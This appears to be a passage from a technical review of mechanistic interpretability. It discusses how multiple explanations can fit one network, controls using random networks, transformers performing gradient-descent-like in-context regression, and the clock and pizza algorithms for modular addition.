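These networks violate the theorem's last condition, so the results go beyond what it guarantees. A network with random weights has no method for the task, so the map must have learned to do the task itself. One exception was a program that stores x₁ until the last step, which stayed near 50% on the comparison task even with flexible maps, probably because the maps were too small. In practice, a flexible map makes it easier for a wrong program to pass but doesn't guarantee that it will.

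### Networks that really do differ

The difficulty discussed so far is that many explanations fit one network. A second difficulty is that networks trained on the same task can have different mechanisms, so an explanation of one may be wrong for another.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* using bracket languages, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method uses a stack, adding each opening bracket to a pile and removing the top one when its matching closing bracket appears. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that seemed to implement this method by attending to the last unclosed bracket.

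Stack-like attention is not necessary, because a head could attend equally to every position if the values of matching brackets cancel. In "([]", suppose "(" contributes v, "[" contributes w and "]" contributes −w. The total is proportional to v, and the feed-forward layer can use this to identify "(" as still open and ")" as the only valid closing bracket.

Wen and colleagues worked out which attention patterns allow perfect prediction at any length, for two-layer transformers whose first layer reports only the type and depth of each bracket. Let o and c be the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its partner, and let q and q′ be its vectors for any two closing brackets. The condition is

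(o − c)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (q − q′) = 0.

A closing bracket may attend more to o than to c, but the difference between the scores of o and c must be the same for every closing bracket. Equal attention meets this condition, and so do many other patterns.

Training produced a wide variety of patterns too. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. To compare the second-layer attention of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, they summed the squared differences between attention weights on one test string. These sums averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to output only bracket type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Much of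 the variety therefore depended on leaving that layer free.

Inspecting a single weight matrix is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues prove that pruning the same larger random network in different ways can closely approximate two transformers that compute different functions, and that the two pruned networks can share any one weight matrix the researcher picks.

These results undermine the kind of evidence Weiss and colleagues used when they compared attention maps by eye, but they do not show that tests of the whole network fail. The networks were far from perfect on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, which suggests that they had not learned a fully correct parsing algorithm. Some may therefore have used different imperfect methods, which a good test ought to distinguish.

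In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar variety by testing sets of components exhaustively. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All were 100% accurate, but they differed in the size of the smallest set of units that carried the answer in at least 90% of swaps. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Five GPT-2-type language models that differed only in their random seed each needed two attention heads for the "John and Mary" task, or two or three under a stricter threshold. A difference in size does not prove a difference in algorithm, since one network may just spread the same quantity over more units.

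### Allowing only simple maps

The most common reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that a network stores each quantity along its own directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis).

In the XOR network, the restriction to linear maps rules out diagram 2. A linear map would split the activations for (1, 1) into two parts, one for OR and one for AND. Since the activations for (0, 0) are both zero, swapping either part into that run leaves only that part. Diagram 2 predicts an output of 1 in both cases, so each part would need a score above 0.5. This is impossible because the two scores must add up to 0, the score for (1, 1).

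Linear maps also gave more sensible results on real networks. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* treats this as intuitive support for linear encodings, but it gives no formal argument, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model.

The drawback is that researchers can miss quantities that a network stores in other ways. On the comparison task, the linear score fell in the third layer while the flexible score stayed near perfect. Either the layer stored the comparisons non-linearly or the flexible map computed them itself, and the scores don't show which. The paper also cites studies that found non-linear encodings, including in recurrent networks trained on sequences.

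An even stricter rule assigns whole units to variables, which assumes that networks store quantities in individual units. Méloux and colleagues used this rule and still found 159 mappings, so restricting the maps does not guarantee a single answer.

Researchers could instead allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity, as they have sometimes done with probes. This assumes that networks store the quantities they use in forms that a simple map can recover. The Pythia results give this some support. A map with eight layers reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, and even before training began, whereas maps with one or two layers did so only later. The complexity needed for high accuracy can therefore reveal differences between stages that the best accuracy does not. But nobody has a principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity, and the weighting could determine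 which program is judged the best match.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always single out one algorithm either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The network still works if either unit alone is set to 0. The two smallest circuits, A alone and B alone, have the same structure, so no general measure of simplicity favors one over the other. Neither fully describes the network, which has both paths.

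### New inputs and new interventions

Interventions can resolve that example. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that contains only A, which leaves only the explanation with both paths. More generally, if some explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can only narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that in larger networks a backup path may matter only in some contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose it.

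Testing on new inputs is an especially useful check on flexible maps. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a fixed network and program, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample of inputs and use it on others. In the language-model experiment, the flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used only names absent from the map's training data. Testing on a random sample of similar examples would have missed this failure.

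This reply assumes that the network stores a quantity in the same way for old and new inputs. If a network encodes two groups of names differently, a map that correctly describes one group will fail on the other. Such a failure limits the claim to the inputs on which the map works, but does not refute it for those inputs. Testing on new inputs is also limited for XOR, which has only four inputs, so few can be held back for the test.

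### Random networks and rival programs

A control that costs little is to repeat the whole analysis, including the search for a map, on networks with random weights. If B random networks give the scores for comparison, the probability of doing as well by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The eight-layer map for Pythia would fail this test, because random models scored as well as trained ones.

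*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than chance, but their results at every layer were statistically indistinguishable from results on 100 randomized copies of the model. The words themselves carry much of the sentiment information, and some of it survives random layers. The test assumes that randomizing the weights destroys the mechanism but leaves this incidental information in place. The result also depends on what the researcher randomizes, such as whether the trained embeddings are kept or replaced.

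A random network is a weak baseline, though. Beating it shows that training put something relevant into the weights, but two incompatible programs could both beat it. A researcher who claims that a network runs a particular program should therefore also test other programs for the same task, using the same kinds of map and spending the same effort on finding them. The most informative swaps are those for which the programs give different outputs, and these may be rare, as they were for the two XOR diagrams. This comparison adds no assumption about storage, but it still depends on the assumptions behind the choice of maps, and it cannot rule out a program that nobody thought of.

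### Accepting more than one answer

A last option is to report every algorithm that passes the tests instead of insisting on one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this when the evidence is not enough to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For someone who wants only to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so reliably may be good enough.

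*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva) treats two algorithms as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. But its congruity score relies on linear maps, so using it means assuming that networks with the same algorithm have activations that are approximately linear transformations of one another.

When several algorithms pass a test, the usefulness of the result depends on what they have in common. If the test allows unrestricted maps, every algorithm for the task passes, and they may share only their outputs. Under a narrower test, all the algorithms that pass might compute the same quantity or rely on the same few components, and researchers can establish that shared property without choosing among them.

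He and colleagues work out how much evidence such a claim requires. Let D be the average evidence per trial, under the best possible experiment, against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. If D is zero, no number of trials can reliably establish the claim. If D is positive, a test that is certain to confirm a true claim, and has at most a probability α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

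ln(1/α) / D

trials. For α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300.

They applied this to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and established 220 of 223 claims about circuits and about how a model refuses requests. The circuit claims were deliberately narrow. A typical one is that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer in more than a given share of swaps. Such a claim assumes that whole heads are sensible units of storage, and it does not specify what the heads compute.

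A claim of rediscovery must also cover what the parts compute, but it does not require a test that singles out one algorithm. Suppose every program that passes a test of a sorting network first computes each number's target position and then moves the number there. The network then matches the engineer's program at that level of detail, even if the passing programs differ in how they compute the positions.

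## Linear regression in context: a match at the level of weights

On one task, linear regression in context, training has produced a network whose weights match those of a hand-built network, up to symmetry. A transformer receives pairs (x, y) that follow an unknown linear rule, such as y = 2x, and must predict y for a new x. Its weights stay fixed while it does this, and the rule changes with every prompt, so it can't memorize the answers.

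Statisticians had good methods for linear regression before any transformer was trained, and these methods can serve as references for what a transformer learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as a reason to study the task and notes that the setting deliberately removes the semantics of language.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, built an attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent on the pairs in its prompt. The step updates only an implicit weight vector w, which the layer uses to predict w · x for that prompt. Training also uses gradient descent, but it changes the transformer's own weights over many prompts.

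For N pairs, the loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

If w starts at zero, the gradient is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step of size η therefore gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_test).

An attention layer can compute this sum. Each token holds one pair, and the last token holds x_test with a 0 in place of the answer. The queries and keys copy the x part of each token, so the score between the last token and pair i is xᵢ · x_test. The values copy yᵢ, and the output matrix multiplies the total by η/N. The sum uses the raw scores, so von Oswald and colleagues use linear attention, which leaves out softmax.

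For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.4 and x_test = 3, the scores are 3 and 6. Multiplying them by the y values 2 and 4 gives 6 and 24, which add up to 30. Multiplying this sum by η/N = 0.2 gives a prediction of 6, which is correct for the rule y = 2x.

A single step finds the exact answer here only because η suits these inputs. With one input variable, the step returns the true slope multiplied by η and by the average of x². Here η is 0.4 and the average is 2.5, so their product is 1. If the inputs were twice as large, with pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), the same layer would compute a slope of 8 instead of 2 and predict 24.

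The exact least-squares solution avoids this problem by dividing. For the original pairs, the slope is Σxy / Σx² = 10/5 = 2. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) explains that attention computes products of its inputs, which is what gradient descent needs for linear regression, whereas the exact solution also needs division. The paper also describes earlier constructions that use layer normalization to divide.

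### The trained layer and the constructed layer

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer from random weights. Each problem had ten input variables and ten pairs, and every training step used new problems. They compared the trained layer with the construction, which they had written in advance except for η, which they tuned.

On 10,000 further problems, the two layers had the same loss and made almost identical predictions. Each layer's prediction is linear in x_test, so its sensitivities, meaning how much it changes with each coordinate of x_test, form the weight vector w that the layer has inferred from the prompt. The two layers' weight vectors were almost perfectly aligned.

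They compared the weights using the query-key and value-output products, and corrected for one further symmetry. Without softmax, multiplying one product by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged. They therefore rescaled the trained products so that the diagonal of the query-key product averaged 1, as in the construction. The trained matrices then looked the same as the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two also had the same loss, but this alone would not prove that the weights were equal, as with the flat paths between language models described earlier. Researchers have also reported an algebraic match between weights for modular addition, but few comparisons reach the level of weights.

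The layers also failed in the same way. During training, every input coordinate lay between −1 and 1. When von Oswald and colleagues widened this range, the loss of both layers rose quickly and by the same amount, because η was tuned for smaller inputs. This is the error in the example above, where doubling the inputs turned a prediction of 6 into 24. The shared failure is good evidence that the trained layer does not compute exact least squares, which would have handled larger inputs correctly.

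In another test, the researchers applied each of the two layers repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both quickly diverged, but with every update scaled by 0.75, both steadily reduced the loss over 50 repetitions.

The match depended on the number of training problems. When von Oswald and colleagues reused a fixed set of 128 problems, the trained layer did not align with gradient descent. With more than 2,048 problems, the alignment was almost perfect.

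### Why the match is so close

A single linear attention layer has few ways to solve this problem. With one input variable, its prediction can contain only three kinds of term, each summed over the pairs and multiplied by a constant:

xᵢ² x_test,  xᵢyᵢ x_test  and  yᵢ² x_test.

If the rule changes from y = 2x to y = −2x, every yᵢ changes sign, and so does the correct answer. The middle term also changes sign, but the other two do not. Since training includes each rule and its opposite equally often, the first and third terms can only add error. The best layer therefore uses the middle term alone, which is the gradient step, and training only has to find the constant η/N.

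With several input variables, the same argument leaves Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ A x_test, where A is a matrix. This is a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step:

w ← w − A ∇L(w).

Plain gradient descent is the special case in which A is η times the identity matrix. Other choices of A allow longer steps in some directions than in others.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the best A when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. If the variances along the distribution's main axes are λ₁, …, λ_d and the prompt has n pairs, the step along axis i should have size

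1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ ).

They proved that a layer with these step sizes is a global minimum of the training loss, up to the rescaling described above. Training is not guaranteed to reach a global minimum, but Ahn and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues later proved that gradient descent does converge to this solution.

The formula shows how a trained layer can improve on the plain construction. Suppose the two input variables have variances 9 and 1, and there are very many pairs. The best step sizes are then 1/9 and 1, and one step recovers both weights almost exactly. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for both weights. A step size of 1/9 recovers the first weight but only a ninth of the second, while a step size of 1 makes the first weight nine times its correct value.

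With only ten pairs, the best step sizes fall to about 0.09 and 0.48. Smaller steps make sense because so few pairs are a noisy sample of the inputs. Ahn and colleagues compare this term in the formula to a regularizer, which shrinks an estimate when data are scarce.

If all the variances equal 1, the formula gives every direction the same step size, n/(n + d + 1), and the best layer is again the plain construction. For ten variables and ten pairs, the step size is 10/21. Even this layer leaves 11/21 of the variance in the answers unexplained, although ten noiseless pairs are enough to determine the rule exactly. The trained layer matches a gradient step because that is the best a single layer of this kind can do, even though a gradient step is not a very good way to solve the problem.

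### More layers and more realistic attention

Stacking copies of the constructed layer gives several steps of gradient descent, because each layer also subtracts what its step has explained from the known y values, leaving the remainder for the next layer. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with several layers, the networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps.

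They could explain the improvement by adding one operation to each step, a variant they call GD++. Besides updating the predictions, each layer changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ XXᵀxⱼ,

where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt and γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they are largest. Suppose XXᵀ has the value 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With γ = 0.1, these become 4 × 0.6² = 1.44 and 1 × 0.9² = 0.81, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. A single step size then suits both directions better.

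GD++ almost perfectly matched a network that applies the same layer twice, and averaging the weights again did not raise the loss. To match a network with five different layers, GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer. The behaviour still matched closely, but averaging the weights now raised the loss in most runs. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that their simple scaling correction is inadequate here because scaling factors in different layers affect one another. Without a better correction, the evidence for deeper networks comes more from their behaviour than from their weights.

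The theory is also weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that certain critical points of the loss in multi-layer networks, where the gradient is zero, correspond to preconditioned gradient descent or to methods like GD++. They did not prove that these points are global minima, although the loss there was close to zero in their experiments with three layers.

The match is weaker for ordinary softmax attention. A single softmax head could not perform as well as a gradient step. Two heads came closer because the unwanted parts of their weight matrices nearly cancelled when added together. Layer normalization also weakened the match.

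Another simplification is that each token contained both x and y. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because its first layer was used to copy each y next to its x.

### Learning a faster method through chain of thought

A language model uses chain of thought when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before answering. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026) studies a one-layer linear attention model that does this for regression. The model has to output the weight vector w itself. At each step it writes a new estimate of w, which becomes another token in its input.

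Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce the successive estimates of plain gradient descent. In the second, it works from its own estimates, and the loss measures how far each one is from the true w. Cai and Cao prove that the trained model then approximates the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum to gradient descent:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ ∇L(wₜ) + βₜ (wₜ − wₜ₋₁).

The last term repeats part of the previous movement. Suppose the true weight is 1, the estimate starts at 0, and each gradient step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first three estimates are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. If each step also adds half of the previous movement, they are 0.1, 0.24 and 0.386.

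No stage of training includes an example of the heavy-ball method. The proof shows that in the second half of the chain, the model's estimates stay close to those of the best heavy-ball method of this form, with the model one step behind. The match therefore extends to the intermediate results as well as the final answer.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The inputs and the true weights follow standard Gaussian distributions, and there is no noise.
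- The number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of variables d, with at least ten pairs per variable.
- The weights start at zero except in a few chosen blocks, and one block stays frozen at zero throughout.
- Training follows the exact gradient averaged over all possible problems, in infinitely small steps.
- The number of reasoning steps grows only as fast as (log d)^(1/4), which is about 1.9 when d is a million.

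A close match also requires very large problems. For a relative error of 0.1, the bound on d is proportional to a number above a trillion. Cai and Cao point out that a relative error of 0.5 is enough to establish the faster convergence, and this requires a far smaller d.

Restricting the weights can build in part of the solution. In a related model from *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), training can change only one matrix. The layer computes the gradient by design, and training determines how the layer transforms it. Cai and Cao leave much more of the model free, so their result is better evidence of what training finds.

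### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that larger trained transformers use a second-order method instead of gradient descent. Such a method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. The main example is iterative Newton, which approximates a division by repeated multiplication.

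For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the exact slope is 10/5. Iterative Newton finds 1/5 by repeating m ← 2m − 5m², and its estimate of the slope at each step is 10m. The table compares these estimates with those from gradient descent (η = 0.2) when both methods start from a slope of 1.

| Steps | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
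| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Each gradient step halves the error, while each Newton step squares the relative error. Four Newton steps reduce the error as much as 15 gradient steps, and five reduce it as much as 31.

Fu and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with softmax attention, trained on problems with 20 variables. They fitted a new readout to each layer, then found how many Newton iterations and how many gradient descent steps best matched that layer's predictions. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, increasing by hundreds across some single layers.

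Another test used inputs with 100 times more variance in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. The transformer had only twelve layers, so it could not plausibly have carried out 2,000 ordinary gradient steps.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. Another second-order method, BFGS, showed a similar pattern, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this kind. They also constructed a transformer that runs one iteration of iterative Newton per layer. The trained network advances by about three iterations per layer, so it can't simply be a copy of that construction. They compared predictions from each layer, but did not intervene on the network or compare weights.

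Later work on linear attention suggests that the two accounts are more similar than they look. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. They could reduce the eight heads per layer to one with little loss of accuracy. The remaining weight products were almost diagonal, with three numbers per layer. An update rule read from these weights reproduced the activations at every layer, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006.

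For ordinary regression, this rule is GD++. Lutz and colleagues prefer to describe it as a relative of Newton's method, because its repeated changes to the inputs even out the differences between directions. They prove that it converges at a second-order rate, but the proof uses the constants 1/3 and 1. The trained networks had values of about 1 and 1.9, so the proof does not directly cover them.

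The disagreement over GD++ is therefore partly about how to describe one set of weights. Plain gradient descent and plain Newton's method converge at different rates, so a network's convergence can't match both, but GD++ combines gradient steps with a correction for curvature. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) reports a related mixture on noisy problems, where trained networks learned a form of preconditioned gradient descent with momentum-like behaviour and adjusted their steps to the noise. These results don't settle what Fu and colleagues' softmax transformers do, because nobody has read an update rule from their weights in the same way.

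### Does this explain in-context learning in language models?

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that mechanisms like theirs are responsible. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the evidence shows only that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent and that training on regression prompts can produce those weights. Language models train on ordinary text rather than on a series of regression problems.

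One of their weaker arguments is that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the constructed query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices are far less sparse. Rotating the residual stream fills in the zeros without changing what the network computes, so a lack of zeros does not rule out the construction.

Changing the order of the examples is a better test. The constructed layer adds up its pairs, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied considerably, so the model cannot be using a method that treats all the examples alike.

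It does not rule out every form of gradient descent. In most language models, each token can attend only to earlier ones. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this restriction turns the construction into online gradient descent, which takes the examples one at a time and may not converge to the best solution. Its result depends on the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues found LLaMA more sensitive to order than two sequential variants, SGD and Adam, but they tested these by fine-tuning the model's actual weights, and fine-tuning may not behave like an implicit update inside a forward pass.

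They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples across four language tasks. The two changed the model's output probabilities in clearly different ways. On news classification, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, roughly what in-context learning achieved with far fewer. They also fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer to imitate an implicit model. They could not search all the other subsets of weights, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

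Some evidence for the hypothesis fails the random-network control described earlier. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones on measures of similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent.

A more recent argument for the link has a similar problem. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in the weights of its feed-forward layer. As the prompt grows token by token, these changes form a sequence that can be written as gradient descent. But as the paper acknowledges, any sequence of additions can be written this way. If a weight goes from 2 to 5, that is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −3w. The result holds for any prompt and any weights, even random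 ones, so it can't show that the network learned gradient descent during training. To show that, researchers would need to show that the loss measures error on the task in the prompt. Dherin and colleagues derive such a loss, the squared error from von Oswald and colleagues' construction, for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

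## Modular addition: several algorithms for one task

Networks that reach 100% accuracy on modular addition can work in different ways, whereas a single linear attention layer has only one good way to do regression. The task is to add two numbers, a and b, with sums wrapping around at the modulus p. With p = 12, as on a clock face, 8 + 6 gives 2. The network receives a and b as symbols with no numerical meaning and must output one of p possible answers. Researchers usually train it on some of the p² pairs and test it on the rest.

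### The clock

In the clock algorithm, the network first places every number on a circle. For a whole-number frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the point

(cos wa, sin wa).

The network then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

Finally, it compares the resulting point with the point for each candidate answer c. The score for c is the dot product of the two points, which equals

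cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c is the correct answer.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, each number is 30 degrees further round the circle than the last. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.87.

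Nanda and colleagues described this algorithm after examining their transformer for addition modulo 113. It requires the network to multiply one input by the other, which attention can do.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, removed that option. They fixed a transformer's attention so that it always weights the two numbers equally, which means that only the average of the two embeddings reaches the feed-forward layer. The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint:

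cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction is half the angle of a + b, so the network has to double it. Doubling also removes an ambiguity. Modulo 12, both 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 give 2, but their midpoints are on opposite sides of the circle, at 30 and 210 degrees. Doubling sends both to 60 degrees. The score for c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

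A ReLU layer can approximately double an angle because it can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210 degrees. Subtracting the absolute value of the second coordinate from that of the first gives 0.32, the new horizontal coordinate. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.61, the new vertical coordinate. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63 degrees, which is closest to the position of 2.

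Trained networks do this more accurately by using many neurons. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes*, the feed-forward layer approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle. Each neuron has its own phase φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area. The doubling comes from the weights, since each neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase. For the four main frequencies of one network, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%.

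The pizza algorithm's weakness is the factor that multiplies its score. All four sums below equal 2 modulo 12, and for each of them the clock algorithm would give the correct answer a score of 1 and the neighbouring answers 0.87.

| Sum | Difference a − b | Pizza score for 2 | Pizza score for 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
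| 10 + 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The same is true of any two numbers that differ by 6. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but some pairs are nearly opposite. With p = 59, the factor falls as low as 0.027, so a little noise can change the answer.

Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

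### What decides which one a network learns

Zhong and colleagues compared the network with fixed attention to an otherwise similar one with ordinary attention, both trained with p = 59. They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect a score. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the effects are identical. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, because the network multiplies them. Symmetricity was 99.4% for the network with fixed attention and 33.4% for the one with ordinary attention.

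Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm. The two networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85. An exact clock algorithm would give every correct answer the same score, so both spreads would be zero and the ratio undefined. In practice, a high value means that a network's departures from the clock formula do not follow the pizza algorithm's pattern.

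"The Clock and the Pizza" reports results from many transformers trained with different mixtures of ordinary and fixed attention. At a width of 128, the pizza algorithm dominated when the share of ordinary attention was low, and the clock algorithm took over above a fairly sharp transition point. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher share. The paper attributes this to extra width strengthening the linear layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers however wide the network is.

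These two algorithms do not cover every network. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Other embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the corresponding algorithms for future work.

Researchers discovered both algorithms by analyzing trained networks. Finding either one in another network therefore shows that the mechanism recurs, but not that training rediscovered an engineer's design.

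### Weights built from partial solutions

A closer comparison with constructed weights comes from Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*. The framework, called CoGS, covers networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input instead of applying ReLU. Suppose a unit works at a single frequency, computes

(cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β))²,

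and contributes to the score of answer c with weight cos(wc − γ). Multiplying this out gives one useful wave,

cos(w(a + b − c) + α + β + γ),

and several unwanted ones. The engineer's problem is to choose phases for a group of units so that the useful waves reinforce one another and the unwanted ones cancel.

Three units can do most of this. If the first has all three phases at 0 degrees, the second at 120 and the third at 240, their useful waves have total phases of 0, 360 and 720 degrees, so they line up. Most unwanted waves are 120 degrees apart and cancel. The exceptions are cos(w(2a − c)) and cos(w(2b − c)), which favour the wrong answers 2a and 2b.

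Two units can cancel those exceptions. One has all phases at 0 degrees, and the other has α = 0, β = 180 and γ = 180. Tian defines a way of multiplying such partial solutions, which pairs every unit of one with every unit of the other and adds their phases. An unwanted wave disappears from the product if it cancels in either factor. Multiplying three units by two gives six:

| Unit | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
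| 1 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 120° | 120° | 120° |
| 3 | 240° | 240° | 240° |
| 4 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 120° | 300° | 300° |
| 6 | 240° | 60° | 60° |

The phases in every row add up to a multiple of 360 degrees, so the useful waves reinforce one another and everything else cancels. The network therefore computes exactly the clock's score, even though it has no attention.

Four units per frequency, arranged in a two-by-two product, are nearly enough. They leave an error that depends on c but not on a or b, and a single six-unit group at another frequency can cancel this error for all the four-unit groups. With a modulus of 127, there are 63 frequencies, so the smallest construction of this kind needs 6 + 62 × 4 = 254 units. Memorizing every pair separately is also a valid solution, but it takes 127² = 16,129 units.

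Tian trained networks with 512 hidden units and moduli of 23, 71 and 127, using five random seeds for each. Tian then searched exhaustively for ways to factor the learned weights at each frequency into partial solutions. About 95% of the four-unit and six-unit groups factored with small errors. The table shows the forms these groups took.

| Modulus | Predicted four-unit form | Predicted six-unit forms | Other |
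|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| 71 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 127 | 83% | 16% | under 1% |

The constructions leave some phases free, so the trained weights match families of weights rather than one exact set. The match is still far more specific than agreement on an algorithm, since it covers how many units handle each frequency and how their phases relate. Tian already knew from earlier studies that trained networks use waves for this task, so finding waves was unsurprising. The factorization is better evidence of rediscovery because it comes from the algebra of the loss.

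Some equally correct constructions never appeared in training. One multiplies the three-unit group above by a different group of three, which gives nine units per frequency. Tian leaves explaining its absence to future work, but a plausible cause is weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A unit's contribution to the score is a product of three weights, so if n units share the work equally, each weight has a size proportional to n^(−1/3), and the penalty grows as n^(1/3). The penalty for nine units is therefore about 14% larger than for six.

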